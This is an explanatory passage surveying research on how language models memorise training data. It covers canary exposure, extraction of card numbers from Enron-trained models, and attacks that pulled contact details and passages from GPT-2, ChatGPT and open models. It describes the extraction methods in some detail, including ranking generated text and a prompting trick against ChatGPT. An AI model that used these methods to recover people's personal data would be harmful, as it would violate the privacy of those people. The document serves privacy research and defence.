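Planted canaries are artificial, and a model could conceivably treat them differently from secrets that people write at work. Carlini and colleagues therefore used the Enron emails, several hundred thousand messages between employees of the energy company. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission released them during its investigation of the firm. Some employees had emailed card and social security numbers.

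The team removed attachments, quoted replies, automatic messages and company-wide emails. They sorted the remaining text by sender and trained a separate model for each person who had sent at least one secret. Each model was a character-level LSTM with two layers of 1,024 units, compared with 200 in the earlier experiments. They stopped training each model when it predicted unseen text best. The senders' files ranged from about 1.7 to 5.7 MB, roughly the size of the financial news text.

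The results cover ten secrets from six senders. The number of occurrences comes from the earlier version of the paper:

| Sender | Type of number | Occurrences | Exposure | Extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | card | 2 | 52 | yes |
| B | social security | 2 | 13 | no |
| C | social security | 1 | 16 | no |
| C | social security | 1 | 10 | no |
| C | social security | 1 | 22 | no |
| D | social security | 3 | 32 | yes |
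| F | social security | 1 | 13 | no |
| G | card | 1 | 36 | no |
| G | card | 1 | 29 | no |
| G | card | 1 | 48 | yes |

The search recovered three of the ten: two card numbers and one social security number. One of the card numbers had occurred only once. Sender G had sent two other card numbers, also once each, but the same model memorised them much less well. Sender B's number occurred twice and reached an exposure of only 13, so memorisation depends on more than how often a number occurs.

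The social security number from sender D fits the extraction threshold found with the planted canaries. Its estimated exposure of 32 bits is above the maximum of about 30 that nine digits allow, and it falls between the level where extraction never worked and the level where it always did.

The two extracted card numbers do not fit this rule. The maximum exposure for sixteen digits is about 53 bits, so exposures of 48 and 52 should both have been too low for extraction. Taken at face value, an exposure of 48 means that about 35 card numbers were at least as likely as the real one, yet the search recovered the real one. Carlini and colleagues do not explain why. A developer who treated every exposure below the maximum as safe would have cleared two card numbers that an attacker could recover.

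Not all of the seven failures are reassuring. Sender C's social security number, with an exposure of 22, would have been on a list of about 240 candidates that the model rated at least as likely as the real one. That might be short enough for someone to find the number by checking each candidate against another source. The list would have had nearly a million entries for the social security number with an exposure of 10, and almost 19 million for sender G's card number, which had an exposure of 29.

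### What the attacker needs to know and see

Carlini and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the secret's format, including its length and which characters are allowed. This is a reasonable assumption for card and social security numbers, whose formats are public, but much less so for a password of unknown length. The method offers little help with a sentence about someone's illness, which could take almost any form. The tests with different amounts of context showed that knowing the surrounding words also helps, and an attacker may have to guess what someone wrote before a card number.

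The search also depends on seeing the model's probabilities. Someone who sees only the finished text has to generate many answers and look for promising ones. Hayes and colleagues suggest that developers can reduce this risk by limiting each user's queries. A strict limit would also hinder the shortest-path search, even though its 100,000 queries are far fewer than 10¹⁶.

For the Enron secrets, Carlini and colleagues give the search time as less than an hour in one part of the paper and a few hours in another. They warn that a real attack may not be as fast. They ran the model on their own machines, where they could batch queries, and their figures exclude the time needed to query a remote service.

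The models in the Enron test were also unusually favourable to an attacker. Each had trained on one person's mail, so anyone who recovered a number would know who had sent it. A single card number also made up a larger share of the text than it would in a bigger dataset, about one character in 100,000 for a 1.7 MB file. Smart Compose, which trained on the mail of millions of people, showed no sign of memorising canaries planted once.

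Even in small models, secrets are harder to extract when there are many of them. In the earlier version of the paper, Carlini and colleagues planted different numbers of social security numbers in the financial news, each after its own distinctive opening words. A single number planted once was extractable in 80% of cases. With ten numbers planted once each, the expected share fell to 11%, and with 500 it was 0.1%. Repetition largely cancelled this effect. When each of the 500 numbers occurred five times, 98% were extractable.

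## Why ordinary training keeps rare details

Training can leave a person's card number in a model's parameters even though the number does not help the model predict anyone else's text. This happens partly because of how gradient descent treats a sentence that the model cannot yet predict.

### How one sentence leaves a trace

A model computes a score for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. If it gave the correct token a probability of p, training raises that token's score in proportion to 1 − p. The model soon predicts most tokens in ordinary English well, so these increases become small. The digits of a random number each stay at about p = 0.1 until the model learns them, so until then the increases stay close to their maximum size.

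What happens to the rest of the text depends on how similar the gradients are. Suppose training takes a small step on sentence B alone. The loss of another sentence A then changes by about

change in loss(A) ≈ −η × (g_A · g_B)

where g_A and g_B are the two gradients. Their dot product is positive when they point in similar directions. If A and B are the same sentence, it is the squared length of the gradient, so the loss falls. Two sentences about bond prices share grammar and vocabulary, so a step on one usually helps with the other, which is how a model learns general patterns. But hardly any other sentence has a bearing on which digits follow "The random number is". Steps on other text may raise the canary's loss or lower it, and much of the gain survives until the next pass. Text with the same opening and different digits would undo it more reliably, but the financial news contains none.

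Carlini and colleagues recorded this process in their small network. They trained it on a tenth of the financial news, with the canary near the beginning and the text always in the same order, and estimated the exposure after every batch. Exposure jumped after each batch that contained the canary, then fluctuated and drifted down until the next one, so training on the other text undid some of the change. Exposure was 3 after one epoch, or full pass through the data, and 8 after three. One unplanted canary in eight would reach 3 by chance, so the timing of the jumps is better evidence of memorisation than the exposure after one epoch.

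### Memorisation before overtraining

The network memorised the canary before it began to overtrain. Overtraining begins when the loss on unseen text starts to rise while the loss on the training text continues to fall. To test whether overtraining caused the memorisation, Carlini and colleagues trained the network on only 5% of the financial news, so that it would overtrain quickly. The loss on unseen text was lowest at epoch 10. Estimated exposure rose until the same epoch and was slightly lower by epoch 40, although the canary ranked first throughout that period.

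Carlini and colleagues conclude that unintended memorisation "seems to be a necessary component of training". But a test of one canary in one small network supports only the weaker claim that the network memorised the canary while it was still learning useful things.

More recent evidence differs on what happens afterwards. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on invented job applications, student essays containing real contact details, and medical cases with invented patient identifiers. Memorisation kept rising until training had run for roughly ten times as many epochs as it took to reach the lowest validation loss (the loss on held-out text), and then levelled off. A limit in the earlier experiment partly explains the difference, because the canary already ranked first by epoch 10 and its true exposure could not rise further.

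Both experiments show that stopping at the best moment for accuracy does not prevent all memorisation. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also explain why this protects rare details least. They added a few examples to 2,000 ordinary job applications. Each added example asked for an applicant's favourite number, a random four-digit number that appeared nowhere in the input. When they trained on the added examples alone, validation loss was lowest after one epoch, because there was nothing general to learn. When they trained on the mixture, validation loss kept improving for several more epochs as the model learned from the ordinary applications, and each epoch gave it another pass over the random numbers. The model memorised these numbers far more strongly when they made up 1% of the data than when it trained on them alone, and this did not show in the average loss.

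### Weight decay, dropout and quantisation

Carlini and colleagues tried three standard tools against overtraining. Weight decay adds a penalty for large parameters. On the 5% sample, it reduced overtraining and helped the network predict unseen text, but the canary's exposure did not change. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step. The researchers trained ten models at each of several dropout rates, from 0% to 90%. Rates up to 20% left accuracy about the same and had no statistically significant effect on memorisation, while rates above 30% made the network less accurate.

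The third was quantisation, which rounded the parameters and shrank the network to about 0.6 MB. The network retained the canary, and its loss on unseen text rose only from 1.18 to 1.19.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found much the same in 2026 with a longer list of methods, including dropout, weight decay and clipping large gradients. Most of these left memorisation close to the level in an unprotected model. They argue that such methods respond to the size of a gradient or the confidence of a prediction, and so cannot distinguish a hard pattern shared by many records from a detail that belongs to one. Their own method penalises a token only when the model gives it a higher probability than a second model trained on the other half of the data. It removed most of the memorisation with little loss of accuracy, though it offers no formal guarantee.

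### Settings that change the amount

Other choices, which developers usually make for speed or accuracy, had larger effects. Carlini and colleagues compared several kinds of network with about 620,000 parameters each. Recurrent networks, such as the LSTM, had estimated exposures of 35 to 38, compared with 18 to 24 for convolutional networks, which look at a fixed window of preceding text. But the convolutional networks were also worse at predicting text, with losses of 1.24 to 1.29 against 1.16 to 1.18 for the recurrent networks, so a convolutional network of equal accuracy might not memorise less.

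Batch size gives a cleaner comparison, because models of the same size reached nearly the same loss whatever the batch. These are average exposures over ten models for three sizes of LSTM:

| Examples per batch | 50 units | 150 units | 250 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.7 | 6.9 | 6.4 |
| 64 | 4.8 | 19.2 | 21.3 |
| 128 | 9.9 | 25.9 | 35.4 |
| 256 | 12.3 | 26.4 | 31.2 |
| 1,024 | 15.7 | 26.7 | 24.4 |

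Larger batches mostly led to more memorisation, at least up to a batch size of 128. Carlini and colleagues do not explain this result, which is surprising because averaging over a larger batch gives the canary's gradient a smaller weight. Larger batches may leave fewer updates between occurrences of the canary, and so fewer chances to disturb what the model has learned of it. Using small batches to reduce memorisation would slow training, because they prevent developers from spreading the work over many processors. The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, made no significant difference to memorisation among models of equal accuracy.

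Carlini and colleagues also trained a word-level model on 500 MB of Wikipedia many times with different settings, inserting a canary of eight random words five times in the training data for each run. The most accurate model memorised the canary well enough for it to be extracted, but others with similar accuracy memorised it much less. A developer who measured the canary's exposure in each model could therefore choose a safer one with little loss of accuracy.

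"The Secret Sharer" found that repetition increased memorisation in every kind of model it tested. In an English-Vietnamese translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs, a planted social security number had an exposure of about 10 after one insertion and was completely memorised after four. Smart Compose, trained on about a billion sequences, reached an exposure of 10 only after 10,000 insertions, which is also one per 100,000 sequences. The match may be a coincidence, because the two tests used different canaries and the translation model probably went through its data more often. Still, it suggests that we can predict little about memorisation from the number of occurrences without knowing the size of the dataset.

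### Whether accurate learning requires memorisation

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that some memorisation is necessary rather than a side effect that better training might avoid. He considers classification, where a model assigns labels to examples such as photographs of birds. Each label covers many small groups, such as a certain species seen from below, and many groups are so rare that the training data contains only one example of each. If the model cannot work out that example's label from the rest of the data, it has to memorise the label to label the group correctly.

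Some of these single examples come from groups that will turn up again. Others are outliers that practically never will. A learner that has seen one example of each cannot tell which is which, so it has to memorise the useless ones to be sure of keeping the useful ones. Feldman puts a price on failing to do so:

expected error ≥ best possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of single examples the model gets wrong)

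Here τ₁ is the average frequency of a group, given that exactly one of its members appeared in the training data. In Feldman's worked example there are 50,000 groups and 50,000 training examples, and the group frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the tenth most common group is a tenth as common as the first. About 17% of the examples are then the only one from their group, and τ₁ is about 0.47/50,000. With ten equally common labels, the best possible model has an error rate of about 15%, and a model that does not fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

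This does not carry over directly to a card number, because Feldman's proof covers the memorisation of labels, and the paper notes that neural networks memorise much more. But a language model can be treated as a classifier whose label is the next token. Memorising a string of digits then improves its predictions only if the same digits recur in the same context. A bank's helpline number might well recur and a customer's card number probably will not, but if the learner has no information that distinguishes them, memorising either has the same expected benefit.

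A model trained on thousands of emails could in principle learn that the digits after "my card number is" differ from person to person. The Wikipedia experiment also suggests that a model doesn't need to memorise canaries to be accurate, because models of similar accuracy differed greatly in how well they had memorised the same canary. Feldman shows that ignoring all rare examples reduces accuracy, which is compatible with ignoring a particular useless one without any loss.

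Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, extend the argument to useless details. In one of their problems, each example is a string of d bits. Members of a group agree at certain positions and have random bits everywhere else. A learner that has seen only one string from a group doesn't know which positions matter, so it has to keep most of the string, random bits included. They prove that any learner with close to the best possible accuracy satisfies

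I(X; M | P) = Ω(nd)

where X is the training data of n examples, M is the model, and P is the true distribution of the data. The left side is the information that the model holds about its particular training examples, beyond anything true of the data in general. The right side means that this information grows at least in proportion to the total number of bits in the training data. They prove a similar result for a simplified version of next-token prediction.

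Brown and colleagues assume that the groups are unrelated, which they call a significant simplification for language. They prove that the model contains the information, but not that an attacker could extract it efficiently. For personal details, it matters whether the learner can separate the useful part of a record from the rest. It probably can for a card number. But if a rare disease appears in only one patient's notes, a model may be unable to tell which details belong to the disease and which to the patient.

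*Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) shows that less memorisation is necessary when a group, such as patients with the disease, has more examples. In a problem where examples scatter around a centre in d dimensions, the minimum falls roughly as d/n, where n is now the number of examples from the group. For the bit strings it falls much faster, roughly as d/2²ⁿ. The examples have to be different, such as notes from other patients with the same disease, because further copies of one patient's notes do not help the learner identify which details are irrelevant.

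*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorisation also helps a model handle new cases, because the model can combine rare examples it has memorised.

### How much a model can hold

A model's size limits how much it can memorise, although the limit is generous. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this limit in *How much do language models memorize?* by training transformers, the kind of network behind current chatbots, on random tokens. Random tokens contain no general patterns, so a model can get better at predicting them only by storing them. As the datasets grew, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits instead of 16 for each parameter raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. A model can therefore store far less than its file size suggests, which fits the Secret Sharer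 experiments, where the canary survived rounding of the model's parameters.

If the same figure held for the small LSTM, its 600,000 parameters could store about 2.2 million bits, or 0.27 MB. That is far too little to hold the 1.7 MB of compressed financial news, but a nine-digit canary needs only 30 bits. The figure depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.78 bits per parameter for networks that had to memorise random labels. Even at that rate, the LSTM could store more than 15,000 nine-digit canaries.

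Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorised individual passages until the models reached their storage capacity. As the dataset grew beyond that point, the models stored less about particular passages and more about general patterns. Models trained on the largest datasets reproduced training passages no more often than passages they had never seen.

This is reassuring about the average passage, because a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the example Morris and colleagues use, would have room for only about 0.002 bits per token. But its total capacity of about 29 billion bits could also store nearly a billion nine-digit numbers, and the average doesn't show how the model divides that capacity among passages. Morris and colleagues also removed duplicates with great care, so their result is weak evidence about whether a model would memorise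 a phone number that appears on forty web pages.

### Repetition and model size

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured memorisation in models whose training data still contained duplicates. They gave GPT-Neo models, with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, the beginnings of passages from their training data and checked whether the models reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. In a sample that over-represented repeated passages, a model ten times larger reproduced 19 percentage points more of them. The 1.3-billion-parameter model completed 40% of the passages, while a GPT-2 model of similar size, trained on different text, completed 6%. Better general prediction alone therefore does not explain why larger GPT-Neo models reproduced more passages.

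The share also rose with the logarithm of the number of repetitions, which is one reason developers remove duplicates. It rose with longer prompts too, and the largest model completed 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450.

The effect of model size is less certain in fine-tuning. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that larger models memorised more when training ran too long, but found no consistent pattern when training stopped at the lowest validation loss. A higher learning rate more clearly increased memorisation, even among models with the same training loss, but the researchers could not say why.

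In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) tested how repetition affects the memorisation of email addresses and phone numbers. They planted 800 of these in the fine-tuning data, each between 1 and 50 times, and trained four models for three epochs. They then gave each model the text before each address or number and let it complete the rest with its most likely tokens. Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 16.4% of the details planted five times, 64.4% of those planted ten times and 94.7% of those planted twenty times. Gemma 2 2B reproduced 46.9% of those planted five times. Gemma 3 1B stayed near zero up to ten occurrences, then reached 7.7% at twenty and 61.7% at fifty.

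Each frequency group contained different details, so some groups could have been easier to memorise. To rule this out, Noor and colleagues retrained Gemma 2 with the same 50 details at each frequency. It reproduced none of them at one occurrence, 36% at five, 90% at ten and 98% at fifty. Repetition caused the increase, but models differ, so no single count is safe for all of them.

Even within one model, how strongly a detail is memorised depends on more than how often it occurs. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to sort banking queries and planted four-digit codes, or canaries, eight times each. With a constant learning rate, median exposure was 3.68 when all eight occurrences fell in the first fifth of training and 13.29, the maximum, when they fell in the last fifth. When the learning rate declined over the run,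 as it often does in practice, the order reversed, and median exposure was 8.76 for early canaries and 1.32 for late ones. Exposure also depended on the other canaries in the data. Codes planted four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when every canary occurred four times, but reached the maximum when other canaries occurred more or fewer times.

### Details the model can copy

Schwarzschild and colleagues found that the largest effect came from whether the secret code appeared in the model's input. In this type of fine-tuning, each example has an input and a target answer, and only the answer's tokens count towards the loss. The answer always contained the code, but the researchers blacked it out of the input in some runs and left it there in others.

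Median exposure reached its maximum by 16 occurrences when the code was blacked out in the input. When the code was visible, median exposure was still below 1.2 after 64 occurrences, about what an unplanted code would score. The models trained with the code visible had learned to copy whatever code was in the input. Given a different code, they always produced the new one, and without a code in the input they could not reproduce the original.

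This is what the 1 − p rule would predict. Once a model has learned to copy, it gives every correct digit a probability close to 1, so training does little to link the code to a customer's name. If the code is missing from the input, the model can lower the loss only by storing that link. Codes disguised with a reversible transformation usually fell in between.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues saw a similar pattern with invented job applications in which a hidden rule determined each applicant's portal number. When the rule was simple, the model learned it and had memorised almost nothing by the time validation loss was lowest, but it memorised the individual numbers if the rule was too hard to learn.

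A model can still memorise details that it could copy from its input. In another test, the model had to copy an applicant's email address, phone number and postal address out of a file. It memorised little before validation loss reached its lowest point, but began to store these details when training continued.

A language model's initial training is closer to the blacked-out case. The loss covers every token, including a phone number's first appearance in a document, which the model usually has to predict from text that does not contain the number. The model can copy the number only in later mentions.

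## Personal details recovered from large language models

The Secret Sharer experiments recovered card numbers from small models trained on a few megabytes of text. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had thousands of times as many parameters (1.5 billion) and was trained on thousands of times as much text (40 GB of web pages). In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) showed that GPT-2 had memorised individual passages, even though its loss on the training text was only about 10% lower than on unseen text. Many researchers had taken such a small gap to mean that a model had memorised hardly any individual passages.

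### GPT-2: generate, rank, verify

Their attack needs no knowledge of what the training text contains. They first had GPT-2 generate 600,000 passages of 256 tokens each. The model started two thirds of these from nothing, and for half of those it used a high temperature over the first 20 tokens to vary the openings. It generated the remaining third by continuing from five to ten tokens of web text.

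The researchers then ranked the passages by how likely they were to be memorised. Sorting by log-perplexity alone mostly brought up software licences and passages that repeat one phrase, so they also compared GPT-2's score with a second estimate of the text's predictability, such as a smaller GPT-2's score or the passage's size after ordinary file compression. A passage is a good candidate if GPT-2 assigns it a much higher likelihood than the second estimate would suggest. The second estimate provides a baseline, roughly as alternative digits do for a planted canary, where the tester knows the secret's format.

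To check whether GPT-2 had memorised text it generated, researchers took 100 high-ranking passages from each of 18 combinations of generating and ranking method and searched the web for exact matches. OpenAI then checked the passages against the training data. Of the 1,800 passages, 604 contained memorised text, including 67 of the 100 from the best combination. The 604 are only 0.1% of the 600,000 passages GPT-2 generated, but nobody examined the other 598,200.

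Most of the 604 memorised passages were news, licences, log files and similar material. Outside the news, 46 contained people's names. Contact details appeared in 32, half of them for businesses and half for private individuals. One passage gave a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. All of this had been on public web pages, though some of it had since disappeared. GPT-2 also attached real details to the wrong people. In one passage it described the real murder of a woman in 2013 but attributed it to someone who had died in a nightclub shooting in 2016.

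Carlini and colleagues stress that some of the memorised strings came from a single training document, though a string could be repeated within that document and in each pass through the data. One random string of 87 characters occurred ten times in its only document, and GPT-2 was trained for about 12 passes, so it processed the string about 120 times. In a separate test with web links from one long document, the largest GPT-2 reproduced every link that occurred at least 33 times, but none of those listed with 17 occurrences or fewer. The smallest GPT-2 reproduced none of the links without extra help.

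### Open models and ChatGPT in 2023

Checking passages by hand limited how much the GPT-2 study could find. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues automated this step in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). They generated a billion tokens from each of several models and searched for runs of 50 tokens that matched the training data exactly. For models with secret training data, they compared the output with nine terabytes of web text instead. Most models produced hundreds of thousands or millions of different matching runs, and GPT-2 alone produced more than 165,000. These figures cannot be compared with the earlier 604, because one long passage contains many overlapping runs of 50 tokens, but they show that the 2020 attack had worked much better than anyone could confirm at the time.

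When the researchers adapted the same attack to gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, only 0.02% of the output tokens belonged to text copied from the training data. They then found a way of prompting that made the model produce text like that of an ordinary web page instead of conversational replies. This let them recover more than 10,000 different training passages for about $200 in fees. The method did not work on the other commercial models they tried. They reported it to OpenAI 90 days before publishing.

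Nasr and colleagues searched 15,000 of the model's outputs for anything that looked like a phone number, an email or postal address, a social media handle, a name or a birthday. They counted an item as memorised if it also appeared in the nine terabytes of web text. By this measure, 16.9% of the outputs contained memorised personal details. Among outputs with anything that looked like a personal detail, 85.8% contained a memorised one, so the model was usually not inventing them. The researchers were attacking the model, so these percentages are little guide to how often it reveals personal details in ordinary conversations. A match is also better evidence of memorisation for a phone number than for a name, because a common name will appear somewhere in nine terabytes of text whether or not the model memorised it.

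The same study shows that a test can easily miss text a chatbot has memorised. The researchers took 1,000 of the longest passages they had recovered by attacking ChatGPT, gave it all but the last 50 tokens of each, and checked whether it completed them. It completed only 3.5%, while a related model with no conversational training completed 75%. Training the model to act as an assistant had made the passages harder to extract but had not removed most of them.

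### Reciting an address and finding it from a name

Someone looking for a particular person's email address usually knows the person's name but not the text that came before the address in the training data. Huang, Shao and Chang (2022), in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, tested memorisation and association separately. In their terms, a model has memorised a detail if it outputs the detail when given the text that preceded it in the training data. It can associate the detail with its owner if an outsider can obtain it with a prompt they wrote themselves, usually one containing the owner's name.

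They tested this on GPT-Neo, a family of open models whose training data includes the Enron emails, using 3,238 pairs of names and email addresses. They left out Enron's own addresses because most consist of a first name and surname, and so could be worked out from the name. The largest model, with 2.7 billion parameters, reproduced 285 addresses (8.80%) when given the 200 tokens that came before each address in the training data, and 5.47% when given 50 tokens.

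Given only a name, the same model produced between 0% and 1.24% of the addresses, depending on the wording of the prompt. The most successful prompt imitated the heading of a forwarded email. A shorter version of that heading with the same name recovered no addresses, which suggests that even this success depended on the prompt's resemblance to the training text.

Huang and colleagues also tested the best wording on an equal number of addresses that were not in the training data, and the model got 0.19% right. So about six of the 40 addresses that make up the 1.24% could be lucky guesses. Memorisation probably helped with the rest, although 36 of the 40 followed a standard pattern for turning a name into an address.

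The model guessed many more email addresses correctly when the prompt revealed the domain, the part after the @ sign. With five example addresses from the same domain, it got 37% right, but a simple program that applied common naming patterns got 47%. The researchers conclude that an attacker is unlikely to obtain a chosen person's address this way. That conclusion was reasonable for models of this size in 2022, but it may not apply to newer ones, since Staufer's tests of Llama 3.1-8B found many stored links between names and facts, at least for people with Wikidata entries.

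### Apparent leaks that the prompt gives away

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, turn the guessing problem into a general objection. They argue that many reported leaks are reconstructions from cues in the prompt, and that a recovered detail is evidence of memorisation only if the prompt did not already give most of it away. They measure this as

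cue overlap = (longest run of characters shared by the prompt and the detail) ÷ (length of the detail)

after removing spaces and punctuation. Suppose the prompt mentions Maria Keller and the address has "mariakeller" before the @ sign and a seven-letter domain name after it. The prompt already contains 11 of the 18 letters in one run, so the overlap is at least 0.61. (For email addresses, the two parts are scored separately and then averaged by length.)

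Researchers tested three multilingual models in 32 languages, giving each model the 100 tokens that preceded a personal detail in its training data. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, recovered 527 email addresses (1.08%) and 118 phone numbers (0.23%). The average overlap between the prompt and the detail was 0.90 for recovered email addresses and 0.50 for missed ones, compared with 0.85 and 0.18 for phone numbers. When they counted only prompts with an overlap below 0.5, recovery of email addresses fell almost to zero in every language. Many of the recovered phone numbers followed a fax number that differed from them by only one or two digits.

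Prompts that gave only a name recovered an even smaller share of email addresses, 0.06%. About four fifths of the recovered addresses were Gmail addresses, usually formed from the owner's name.

A model may recover a detail with high overlap, such as an address containing its owner's name, either by guessing or from memory. Luo and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 16,826 examples that were not in the training data. At any given level of overlap, the models recovered these about as often as the details they had trained on. If memory had contributed much, they should have recovered the training details clearly more often. This is good evidence that most of the recoveries from these three models were guesses.

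The models' answers to generic requests for lists of contact details are harder to interpret. The largest model produced 140 real email addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers, in each case just under 0.3% of what it generated. The researchers call this negligible, although the number of real phone numbers is large. Some matches may well be coincidences, because web text contains so many phone numbers that an invented one will sometimes match a real one. To separate coincidences from memorised numbers, someone would have to count how often the invented numbers match a comparable collection that the model never saw.

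Luo and colleagues also retested GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on the Enron emails. The average overlap was 0.77 for the 333 addresses it recovered and 0.55 for those it missed. This gap is much smaller than in the multilingual models, and the averages do not show how many addresses GPT-J recovered with little help from the prompt.

Their objection that a model could guess such details is much weaker for random strings. GPT-2 reproduced a 128-bit identifier that occurred in one training document, and ChatGPT produced an exact bitcoin address, which it could not have derived from a naming pattern. The card numbers recovered from the Enron models in 2019 are similarly hard to guess. Guessing also cannot explain why Gemma 2 reproduced far more of the same contact details when Noor and colleagues planted them more often.

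The multilingual tests are consistent with models rarely storing a contact detail that appears once or twice in their training data but often storing one that appears many times, because the tests did not sort details by frequency or include fine-tuned models.

### Contact details from blank email headers

Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, gave GPT-J an email header with every field blank and let it write up to 256 tokens, 5,000 times per run. Averaged over three runs, the output contained 374 different email addresses and 76 phone numbers that were in the Enron emails the model had trained on. An attacker who knew the first twelve words of real training emails would have recovered about as many addresses (413) but more than twice as many phone numbers (180).

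These counts include only details that could be found in the training data. When prompted with sentences that lead up to an address, GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters wrote 1,632 different strings that looked like email addresses, of which 27 were real. When GPT-J was prompted with blank headers, 7.5% were real. Among models that differed only in size, the number of real addresses rose from 6 at 160 million parameters to 263 at 1.4 billion.

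A blank header gives the model no cues in the prompt, but the model can still guess some details. Unlike Huang and colleagues, Makhlouf and colleagues included Enron's own email addresses, and they acknowledge that a model may have produced some by following the company's pattern. It could write an employee's name and derive the address from it, although it would still have had to get the name from somewhere. Phone numbers can also be guessed, because numbers at one company often share their first six digits. That leaves only 10,000 possible endings, many of which may belong to someone.

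The effect of repetition helps to separate guesses from memory. This table combines the results for all seven models and three kinds of prompt that the researchers tested:

| Occurrences in the training data | Email addresses recovered | Phone numbers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 1,806 (0.2%) | 8 of 564 (1.4%) |
| 2–3 | 76 of 23,173 (0.3%) | 135 of 8,566 (1.6%) |
| 4–5 | 49 of 15,864 (0.3%) | 64 of 4,323 (1.5%) |
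| 6–13 | 189 of 28,192 (0.7%) | 245 of 8,238 (3.0%) |
| 14–49 (phones: 14–45) | 335 of 13,232 (2.5%) | 264 of 4,146 (6.4%) |
| 50 or more (phones: 46 or more) | 1,191 of 4,422 (26.9%) | 375 of 1,425 (26.3%) |

A model that only guesses the last four digits of a phone number should get rare numbers right about as often as common ones. The flat rate of about 1.5% for numbers with up to five occurrences could therefore be largely luck, but luck cannot explain the rise to 26% for more common numbers. The evidence for memorisation is a little weaker for email addresses, because a model is also more likely to write the name of someone who appears often, and can then guess the address. Whether the addresses were memorised or guessed, these models posed little risk to a person whose address occurred once in the Enron emails but considerable risk to someone whose signature was copied into fifty messages.

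### Extraction in another language

A developer who tests for leaks only in English may miss some that occur in other languages. Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, took English web passages that led up to a Twitter handle, an email address or a phone number, and had another model translate them into four languages. They searched the web for a sample of the translations and found no copies, so the models had probably never trained on them. They then gave seven models 200 tokens of context and counted exact recoveries. Two of the models show the range:

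| Detail | Model | English | French | German | Italian | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter handles (9,005) | Llama 3.2 3B | 548 | 492 | 389 | 501 | 488 |
| | GPT-J 6B | 1,020 | 426 | 337 | 450 | 444 |
| Email addresses (4,695) | Llama 3.2 3B | 329 | 195 | 183 | 192 | 187 |
| | GPT-J 6B | 726 | 121 | 109 | 114 | 108 |
| Phone numbers (3,000) | Llama 3.2 3B | 388 | 111 | 55 | 103 | 111 |
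| | GPT-J 6B | 495 | 18 | 5 | 16 | 21 |

GPT-J, which was trained mostly on English, could not recover most of the same details from translated passages. Llama 3.2, a multilingual model, still recovered up to 91.4% of the handles and 28.6% of the phone numbers. For email addresses, the highest share was 69.2%, for Qwen2.5 7B in Spanish. Nazare and colleagues think multilingual models represent a passage and its translation similarly, so either can lead to the stored detail. In support, they found that the models' internal activations for an English passage were usually closer to those for a faithful translation than to those for an English paraphrase, though German phone numbers were an exception.

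Cues could also produce much of this pattern. A faithful translation normally leaves people's names unchanged, so a model can guess a handle or an email address from a name in Italian as well as in English. The details that most resemble names survived translation best, and phone numbers survived worst. The researchers did not measure cue overlap or test details that were missing from the training data. They also could not confirm that Llama and Qwen had trained on these passages.

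The paraphrased passages provide some evidence that names alone do not explain the recoveries. When the researchers reworded the English passages but kept the topic and general meaning, the models recovered only a quarter to a third as many handles and email addresses. If names alone were responsible, the drop should have been smaller, unless the rewording also removed some of the names. The phone numbers that Llama recovered from translated passages are harder to attribute to names, although a similar number elsewhere in the passage could have helped.

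### Leakage after fine-tuning

People can easily overestimate how much of the leakage of personal details comes from fine-tuning on private records, which looks riskier than training on web pages. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models to write follow-up plans, using 26,306 discharge summaries from a German hospital. People's names appeared in the summaries but not in the plans the models had to produce. The researchers then gave each model the 50 tokens before a name and checked whether it produced the right name next.

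Llama 3.2 1B got one name right before fine-tuning and one afterwards. When the researchers also supplied the first letter of the name, the number of correct answers rose from 25 to 91, but they covered 15 different names both times. In five repeated runs, the number of correct answers averaged 46 and varied widely. The original model had presumably never seen these private records, so its 25 correct answers must have come from cues or from the frequency of certain German names. Fine-tuning lowered the number of correct answers in two larger models, with 8 and 12 billion parameters.

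The result was different under a looser test, which counted any name from the records, even if it belonged elsewhere. The number of distinct names that Llama 3.2 1B produced rose from 719 to 1,334. The model may have memorised names from the records, or training on German medical text may have made it write common German names more often.

How often a name occurred explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the model produced it. Szep and colleagues suggest that the surrounding text and the usefulness of the name for the task matter more. They also found that fine-tuning could reduce the number of correct dates and postal codes the model produced, because the original model had already been guessing some of them. Without the original model for comparison, all of these correct guesses would have looked like leaks. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues likewise write of their own measurements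 that what counts as memorisation depends on the reference used.

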